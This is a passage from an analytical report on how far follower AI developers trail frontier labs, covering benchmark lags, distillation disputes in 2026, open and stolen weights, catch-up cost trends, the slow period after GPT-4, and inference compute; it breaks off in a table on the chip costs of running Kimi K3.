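The gap can be measured on each benchmark as the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold, typically set every five percentage points, and an open-weight model passing the same one. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such crossings, in data up to roughly the spring of 2026, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. By this count the gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown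 since, whereas Cloutier and colleagues describe it as halving.

Few benchmarks cover every model, so the count depends on someone's judgment of which crossings are genuine. The count may also overstate the gap on private benchmarks. Their owners tend to run open-weight models through outside hosts that promise not to store the data, and some of these hosts run the models with faults that lower their scores. The gap would also look too wide if a leading company had seen some of the supposedly private questions, since its models would pass the thresholds too early.

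Artificial Analysis also added private test sets to its main index in September 2026 "to prevent gaming", and released version 5 in October. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60% of the index now rests on private questions or hidden answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, though Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best score among models that anyone could already download was 32, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome (*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 2026). Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had 36.

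The results by test suggest that the private questions do not explain the whole jump. Artificial Analysis lists as public the two tests where, according to ITHome, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed most clearly. It scored 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions, and 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test that asks whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. Version 5 also replaced older tests with harder and longer ones, which probably widened the gap too. The open-weight models had not become worse in October. As Raschka points out, scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed.

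Epoch AI tested how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers had prepared for. In September 2026 it reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind the frontier, which gives some support to the longer estimates of the lag.

Whether followers are four months behind or eight also matters for explaining why they are close. A tenfold compute gap would produce a lag of about eight to ten months without any copying. If the private tests are more accurate, some of what looks like successful copying may only be familiarity with the public tests.

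### What the leaders have not released

All of these measurements count from the date a leader releases a model, but leaders finish training well before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. For Claude Fable 5, they assume that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use it. On that assumption, Amazon's Ergo arrived more than nine months after Anthropic had a model of Ergo's level. Measured between release dates, the gap is under six months.

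Followers also delay releasing their models, though the visible delays are shorter. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, eight days before Moonshot published its weights. Moonshot was therefore at most 56 days behind Fable 5.1, while people waiting to download the model were 64 days behind.

Unreleased models would matter most in a deliberate pause. If leading companies stopped releasing models but kept training them, as they could under a promise that covered only releases, followers would appear to catch up in public data while the actual frontier moved ahead. OpenAI's abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra is a small example, because the indexes include only models that go on sale. Measuring the lag during a pause would require access to the leaders' internal models.

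### How many developers are near the frontier?

The worry about crowded fields depends as much on the number of followers as on how far behind they are. The table below lists developers with at least one published result that puts them within about six months of the frontier in 2026. The results come from different tests and dates, so the list is generous.

| Developer | Country | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
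| Anthropic and OpenAI | United States | Top five places on the main index, October (Artificial Analysis) |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored two-week-old models from both leaders, February (Epoch AI) |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 matched GPT-5.5 at coding, within three months of its release, July (Artificial Analysis) |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark close to the level Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier, April (Epoch AI) |
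| Amazon | United States | Ergo 177 days behind, December (Raschka) |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, December (Raschka) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tests, July (AISI) |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro five months behind on narrow cyber tasks, over seven on a simulated network, July (AISI) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max a fraction of a point above GPT-5, eight months after it, April (Epoch AI) |

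That makes ten developers, six American and four Chinese. Alibaba's place is the least secure, because without its margin of 0.16 of a point its model would count as more than eight months behind. MiniMax, another Chinese company, might be an eleventh, since *How far behind is open-source AI?* names it among the developers that release models close behind the frontier.

No developer outside the two countries makes the list. Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, scored 26 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index in early November, as Raschka recorded. That was less than half the leader's score.

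The group of developers within six months of the frontier has grown, at least in China. In November 2025 CAISI saw an increasing number of Chinese companies at the frontier of open-weight models, but judged that the best of them still lagged the leading American ones. Far fewer developers have capability equal to the frontier. Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 50 on version 5 of the index. In their SemiAnalysis study, Cloutier and colleagues call these two a duopoly and calculate that they have released a model every 51 days on average in the present era. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag is nearly twice that interval.

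Two developers lead, perhaps eight companies are some months behind them, and all ten answer to one of two governments, so "many actors" does not yet fairly describe the developers who could push the frontier forward. The phrase fits much better for the people who can use and modify a model from a few months ago. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of a year earlier or less. Whether these users could become frontier developers during a long stall depends on what they would still lack once the leaders stopped advancing.

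## How do followers copy the leaders?

Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai stay within months of the frontier with a fraction of the leaders' compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tries to work out how. For each compute-saving method that might explain it, he asks whether the method helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones, because otherwise it would not narrow the gap.

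The test works on a moving frontier and in a budget stall, but not at a ceiling, where even a trick that everyone learns on the same day brings followers closer to the leaders.

### Better methods of their own

A follower can try to invent better methods than the leaders have. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores a model's attempts at a problem against one another. Ho thinks scarcity encourages such work. A company short of compute has good reason to risk trying an idea that might save some, while a leader that tries an unproven idea in a frontier-sized run loses far more if it fails.

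He nevertheless expects the leaders to find new methods faster. Testing whether a method still works at large scale takes compute that followers lack. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, developed the modern Transformer language model (the design behind most current chatbots), the scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

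Leaders also gain most from the methods that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found to work best at large scale, such as the Transformer. The LSTM, which the Transformer replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Other changes, such as a new procedure for adjusting the parameters during training, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

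The evidence for this is thin. The experiments went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the paper extrapolates from there across five orders of magnitude. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted statistical models to the available data and judged such gains negligible. If the newer result holds, much of what looks like a stream of new inventions comes from scaling up a few old ones, chiefly the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. A budget stall would then stop that part of progress for everyone, and followers could get the gains leaders already have only by spending as much as the leaders did.

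A follower could pass the leaders only by developing better methods, because copying can at most bring it level with them. It would have the best chance of doing so during a deliberate pause in which the leaders stopped their research as well as their training runs.

### Leaks, job moves and proof that it can be done

Followers can also pick up the leaders' methods. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and outsiders reconstruct techniques from what companies have made public. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps.

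Followers can sometimes get close to a leader's results with only a hint of its method. Outsiders knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure program, yet within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic did so in about two weeks.

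At best, though, leaked knowledge makes two developers equally efficient, and the difference in compute remains. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers, studying their published models and hiring their staff. Ho cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, an effect too small to make up for a tenfold gap.

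During a stall, a follower could spend months on a new training run without falling much further behind, and methods discovered before the stall would have years to spread. The spread of discoveries could also prolong a stall, because a leader would have less reason to pay for research that might end it if every discovery leaked immediately.

### Distillation

Followers gain most clearly from distillation because, unlike the leaders, they have a stronger model to learn from. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the original, stricter sense, distillation trains a model to match the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token, but customers of a closed model mostly see only the finished text.

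Distillation uses little data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. It started from Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pretrained and published. Ho lists the results on AIME (a mathematics competition for American school pupils), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Model size here means the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

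| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The losses depend heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. The smallest model scores 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

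Ho finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold when measured by GPQA, but by orders of magnitude when measured by MATH. He distrusts figures that differ so much, and looks for models that kept their abilities across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other steps in its training also helped, so Ho treats that saving as an upper bound on distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time in direct comparisons. Ho's weak guess is that distillation saves compute several-fold but probably not tenfold.

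He adds that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that distillation can't replace all of a follower's own training. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher he cites, argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training.

A student model can at best come close to the teacher it is distilled from. While the frontier moves, the teacher is often no longer the best model by the time the student is ready. In a stall, the teacher is still the best, so coming close is enough, and the follower has time to repeat the process with several teachers. The leaders could respond by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers, but they would lose sales when investors are already asking what the last round of spending earned. In a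 deliberate pause, by contrast, leaders who hold back a stronger model give distillers nothing new to copy.

### The dispute of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it described resellers who spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each one it closed. It counted over 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax made more than 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

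At Ho's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, far more than DeepSeek needed to distil R1. DeepSeek collected about 1.5 billion, well under half the amount needed for that distillation. Anthropic's count is therefore much stronger evidence that copying Claude mattered to MiniMax than that it explains DeepSeek's general ability. However, token volume understates how useful some of DeepSeek's exchanges were, in which Claude graded answers for use in reinforcement learning.

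Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it competes with these companies and supports American export controls on chips. It wrote that observers wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the controls fail. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders cannot check those records. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives earlier that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* noted that many people also accuse the American companies of training on others' data without permission.

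In September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the same accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

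The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives some support to the claim about American companies, citing a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

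According to the agencies, Kimi K3 learned from a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation. Both accounts could be partly true. Developers settle a model's architecture before pretraining begins, while Fable 5's output can have shaped only the last stages of K3's training, because Fable 5 went on sale only in June and government testers in Britain and the United States were already examining K3 by August.

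Washington threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List (the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology) over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). The companies relied mainly on technical defences. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which can draw out the model's reasoning. The agencies suggested subtler measures, such as quietly passing suspected distillers to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, a practice these defences do not stop.

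By November the United States was also restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that if Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects its major releases to come at least twelve months apart instead of six. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would hurt some developers' intermediate releases sooner, while losing remote compute would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. That fits Ho's view that distillation helps a follower do more with its compute but does not replace it. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which Khaleej Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), is also consistent with that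 view. It found that distillation is in mainstream industrial use in China, mostly to preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models.

### Published weights

A developer that downloads an open-weight model skips pretraining, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen. The developer can also see the model's full output probabilities, which closed services hide, and the publisher cannot take the model back. Leaders gain little from weights weaker than their own, so open weights strongly favour followers. But they only help followers reach the level of the best published model.

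How far open models can take followers depends on a few companies' decisions, which keep changing. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later planned to keep its next generation closed, then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu moved from closed to open models when it published ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept the best ones closed since mid-2024. Ho attributes these choices to government strategy, chief executives' convictions and commercial incentives.

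If one company published a frontier model during a stall, everyone who could run it would reach the frontier. It is harder to guess whether any company would publish one. Publishing helps a company that is behind win users, and it looks less attractive once the company has a model it could sell at a leader's price. Alibaba already seems to reason this way. But a stall gives many companies years to reach the frontier, and only one of them has to publish anyway.

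### Stolen weights

Ho leaves out theft, though it would pass his test more easily than anything else. Weights are files, and a copy works as well as the original. The thief pays nothing for training and can take a model that its owner never released. In March 2023 somebody posted online the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had shared only with approved researchers. It is hard to know how often anyone steals a frontier model's weights, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. The American accusations of 2026 concerned model outputs, not weights.

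A stall would make stealing a model more valuable. At the recent pace of progress, a stolen model falls behind within months, and the thief would have to steal again or learn to build the next one. In a stall, the model would stay at the frontier until the stall ended, and its owner would have to guard the same files for years. Theft would be most tempting during a deliberate pause, since the leaders might be storing models better than anything on sale. Followers would have less reason to steal as they reached the frontier by other means.

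### How fast does the cost of catching up fall?

Two estimates from December 2025 try to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, and they differ by up to a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its algorithms and data, b:

C = k log F + b

The paper estimates k from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with one recipe, and tracks how b rises over time. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year. The estimate of k uses twelve Llama models from Meta in three families. Taken separately, the families give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The paper leaves out distilled models and assumes that gains are the same at every scale.

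MIRI's sixty-fold estimate tracks the cheapest model at each capability level and takes a weighted average across levels. The median level gives 16-fold. The post's author expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As a check, he compares two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is roughly 40-fold per year.

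Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the sixfold estimate, objected that the method was unreliable. Some versions produce rates as low as 1.2 at one capability level and as high as 10¹⁶ at another. He also thought newer models fit the benchmarks too closely, and that reasoning models appear to need less compute than they do because the method ignores what they use when they answer. He accepted that catch-up runs well above threefold per year. The author predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah predicted about 13-fold, so they disagreed much less than the headline figures suggest.

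Catching up can be faster than advancing because a follower has a stronger model to learn from and already knows that the goal is reachable. The first model to reach a level also often uses more compute than necessary. Grok 3 was the first in MIRI's data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, according to the available estimates. A week of algorithmic progress would not explain a tenfold difference. Leaders may also get diminishing returns from extra compute at the frontier.

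The sixfold figure is therefore the better guide to how fast a leader improves on a fixed budget, and the MIRI range is the better guide to how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. The second rate is the one that matters in a ceiling stall. If budgets are flat, chips improve 1.4-fold per year and methods improve 16-fold, effective compute grows about 22-fold per year. By the lag formula, a follower with a hundredth of the necessary compute then reaches the ceiling in about 1.5 years (ln 100 / ln 22.4). At the sixfold rate, effective compute grows 8.4-fold per year and the same follower needs about 2.2 years (ln 100 / ln 8.4).

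That is probably too optimistic near the top. MIRI's data come from years in which better models kept appearing, so a developer aiming for GPT-4's level in 2025 could learn from much better models. At a ceiling there is no better model to learn from, so the last stretch should be slower than in those data.

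## What happened when the frontier barely moved after GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and nobody released a much better model for the next eighteen months. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130.0, a gain of about 3 points per year. No model beat that score until September 2024, and the top score has risen by 14 points per year since then. Those eighteen months are the closest thing to a test of whether followers catch up when the leaders slow down.

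### How flat was the frontier?

GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led between then and June 2026. None stayed on top for a hundred days, and the median was about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus led by 0.3 points, a small margin given that GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Every score on the index from before September 2024 is below the top of that interval, so this broad measure hardly shows the frontier moving over that period.

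Some abilities did improve. On GPQA Diamond, an especially hard subset of the GPQA science questions, Epoch AI measured 33% for GPT-4 and 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later. That comparison probably overstates the gain, because it uses GPT-4's June 2023 version, which scores four points below the March version on the index. Models could also take in far more text at once. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* lists limits of 32,000 tokens for GPT-4 and a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro eleven months later.

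Starting at GPT-4 also makes the period look flatter, because GPT-4 was a large jump, about 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI's longer fit of 8 points per year before April 2024 starts in December 2021, so it includes both the rise to GPT-4 and the slow period after it.

### Who drew level, and when?

At the end of 2023, no developer besides OpenAI had matched GPT-4. In his yearly review, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the software developer Simon Willison recalls that his previous review included a section called "We don't yet know how to build GPT-4" (Willison, 2024). In 2024, eight developers passed GPT-4's score on Epoch AI's index.

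| Developer | First model at GPT-4's level | Date | Months after GPT-4 | Score | Weights at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 12 | 126.5 | Closed |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 14 | 127.2 | Closed |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 129.0 | Published |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 16 | 127.5 | Published, non-commercial |
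| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 129.1 | Published |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | December 2024 | 21 | 131.0 | Published |
| xAI | Grok-2 | December 2024 | 21 | 130.8 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 21 | 133.1 | Published |

These dates are approximate. Google and xAI may have matched GPT-4 some months earlier, because the index has no score for the first versions of their models. Meta would have matched it in April 2024, with Llama 3 70B, if the comparison were with GPT-4's weaker June version. Meta's date has the best outside support. TIME reported in November 2024 that Epoch AI's researchers, using benchmarks of the time, also put Llama 3.1 405B about 16 months behind GPT-4. Similarly, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4's results on *WeirdML*, a benchmark of odd machine-learning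 tasks, and Llama 3.1 405B was the model that did so.

By the end of 2024, 70 models from 18 organisations ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, according to the part of Willison's review reprinted in OODA Loop's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*. Votes reward style as well as ability, which may be why the Arena has twice as many organisations above GPT-4 as the index does.

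### How they caught up

Most of the labs that caught up with GPT-4 early did so by spending heavily. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A year later it trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵, 47 times as much and nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. Scott Logic cites estimates of $170 million for that run and $79 million for GPT-4, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said GPT-4 cost over $100 million. Meta thus paid more than OpenAI had for a model less than 3 points better, even with two more years of published methods to draw on, so falling costs explain very little of how it caught up.

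By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's scale. They came from twelve developers: seven American companies, three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei), Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold.

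The count of large training runs is less precise than it looks. Where developers had published too little about training, Epoch AI inferred the compute of many language models from their benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For those models, the count partly reflects benchmark performance.

Compute on that scale also did not guarantee a score as high as GPT-4's. Mistral's first Large model used about 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 121.0, five points below GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points above GPT-4 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's compute, which was too little to put it on the list. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B needed less than two-fifths of GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are clear cases of the access effect, and both came at the end of the period, 21 and 18 months after GPT-4 respectively.

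Users felt the fall in cost sooner. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $0.15 for GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and the smaller model scores slightly higher on the index (126.9). The price fell 200-fold in 16 months, far faster than the five- to tenfold yearly fall reported in *The Price of Progress*. Part of the difference arises because this comparison uses GPT-4's launch price, when it had no rivals, and the price of one of the cheapest models to match it. Willison attributes the fall in prices to competition as well as efficiency, and by the end of 2024 he could run a GPT-4-class model on his laptop.

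### How the period ended

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. o1-mini scored 136.6, which raised the record by 6.6 points in a day, compared with 3.8 points over the previous eighteen months. The full o1 followed in December and scored 142.7. Epoch AI found it 20 percentage points ahead of the best downloadable model, Phi-4, on GPQA Diamond, and 29 points ahead on the hardest MATH problems.

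The slow spell might have ended soon even without o1. Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 134.3, a gain of 4.3 points in four months.

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. R1 scored 139.7, above o1-preview (135.8) and 3 points below o1. DeepSeek released the weights, technical report, app and paid service together, and Scott Logic puts R1's price at about a thirtieth of o1's.

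The time open-weight models took to catch up with o1 depends on the test. On Epoch AI's index, R1's May 2025 update came within a point of o1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed it in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched the early reasoning models eleven months after o1-preview, although the post reporting this calls its conclusions tentative.

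DeepSeek could move so fast partly because it had nearly caught up on ordinary models during the slow period. Its ordinary model V3, released less than four weeks before R1, was about a point behind Anthropic's best. DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to V3, and gained 6.6 points by doing so. A developer whose ordinary model was still 10 points behind would probably have ended up well short of o1-preview even with the same method. DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI and Microsoft said they had evidence of this, but according to Scott Logic they never disclosed it.

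Reasoning spread to other companies too. In his next yearly review, *2025*, Willison (2025) calls it a signature feature of models from nearly every other major lab. The eight developers that had matched GPT-4 still advanced at different speeds. Google passed o1-preview's score with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking the day after R1 came out, followed by Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Alibaba and xAI in April. By the middle of May, eight months after o1-preview, Meta, Mistral and Microsoft had no model above it on the index. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April, scored 133.0, about the same as DeepSeek-V3. Meta was among the richest of the eight and had been one of the first to match GPT-4, so catching up while the frontier was slow did not guarantee that a developer would keep up with the next advance.

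### What kind of stall was it?

Judging by released models, the period looks most like a budget stall. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.6 × 10²⁵, and GPT-4o 3.8 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, frontier compute less than doubled in fifteen months, while the longer trend was nearly fourfold growth per year. This evidence is partly circular because Epoch AI inferred several of the figures from the models' scores, so models with similar scores get similar estimates. Separately, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which supports the estimate for that model.

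Cloutier and colleagues attribute the flat frontier mostly to priorities, because OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. Companies still had money, and spending on large training runs was growing 2.4-fold per year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. They were already preparing much bigger runs, including the one that produced Grok 3.

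Followers' budgets were rising even faster than the leaders', so the period is poor evidence that a stall spreads capability by itself. In a lasting budget stall, a follower on a flat budget would stay just as far behind. In 2023 and 2024, however, Meta could increase its compute 47-fold in a year, towards the level at which the leaders had stayed. The record supports the narrower claim that when leaders stop increasing the compute in their models and rich followers keep increasing theirs, the followers catch up in one to two years.

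Extra compute and better methods still raised scores whenever someone used them after GPT-4, so the period gives no evidence about a ceiling on capability. It also doesn't show what a stall would do for small developers. DeepSeek came out of a successful hedge fund with large computing resources, Mistral had tens of millions of euros to spend on training, and the other six developers that matched GPT-4 were large companies or had billions from investors. No university matched it. The number of smaller developers did grow below the frontier. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts 32 models above 10²³ FLOP by 2022 and 127 by 2024, but that threshold is a two-hundredth of GPT-4's compute, and investment was rising throughout.

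Eighteen months was also too short to show what happens in the later years of a stall, when the cost of matching the frontier might fall from tens of millions of dollars to under one million.

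## What could keep a few developers ahead during a stall?

Suppose a stall lasted until matching the frontier cost less than a million dollars and dozens of developers had done it. The leaders could still be far more powerful than the newcomers, because models also cost money to run and the leaders have many more chips to run them on.

### Equal models in unequal numbers

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) examines what happens if developers improve their models mainly by using more computation on each task. He cites Dario Amodei's estimate that a company that has just trained a frontier model can run millions of copies at once on the same chips. If each copy needs a hundred times as much inference to perform at its best, the company can run only tens of thousands. A follower with the same model and a tenth of the chips can run thousands.

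The leader could instead run as few copies as the follower and give each one ten times the computation. Ord has a rule of thumb for what that buys, counting compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

Ten times the inference is therefore worth about five times the pretraining compute, since 10^0.7 is about 5. Under the lag formula, a fivefold gap is a lag of six months at the recent rate of progress (g = 30) and nine months with flat budgets (g = 8.4). A follower with the same model as the leader could still be half a year behind on any hard problem where the leader concentrated its chips.

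The rule has limits, which matter more in some stalls than in others. Ord warns that many ways of using extra inference reach a plateau, and that the gains are largest on tasks with many steps or with answers that a computer can check. In a ceiling stall every method has reached its plateau, so the leader can run more copies of its model but not better ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's work, accepts that extra inference is often the cheapest way to solve a task that a model can solve at all, but adds that reinforcement learning lets models solve tasks that no amount of extra inference would have solved. A follower with a weaker model therefore can't reach the frontier by spending more on inference alone.

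How much the extra copies matter depends on the job. A developer with ten times as many working copies should usually win in research or in selling software. But an attacker needs only enough copies for one attempt at a computer intrusion, and AISI paid $85 or less for each attempt it simulated. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, so a follower with a hundredth of that capacity could still run more than a million.

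Ord also thought that the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would delay their effects. So far the cost has stayed low. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks they succeed at half the time, and that share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. At that price a follower could also use its models profitably, and its supply of chips would limit it long before the cost per task did.

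### What does it take to run the largest open model?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of them are divided among 896 "experts". The model uses only 16 experts for each token, so it computes with about 103 billion parameters at a time. But different tokens need different experts, so all 896 have to stay in the chips' memory, and the memory required determines the minimum cost of running the model.

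At four bits per parameter, 2.78 trillion parameters take up 1.39 terabytes, but the published files total 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model use more precise numbers. AMD (2026) loaded the model onto eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 GiB of memory each. The weights fill 191 GiB per chip, and one conversation of a million tokens adds another 14 GiB, leaving nearly 30% free before other overheads. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, however, reports that the model barely fits on an Nvidia server with eight B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s.

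Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost as follows.

| Chips | Cost of the chips | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
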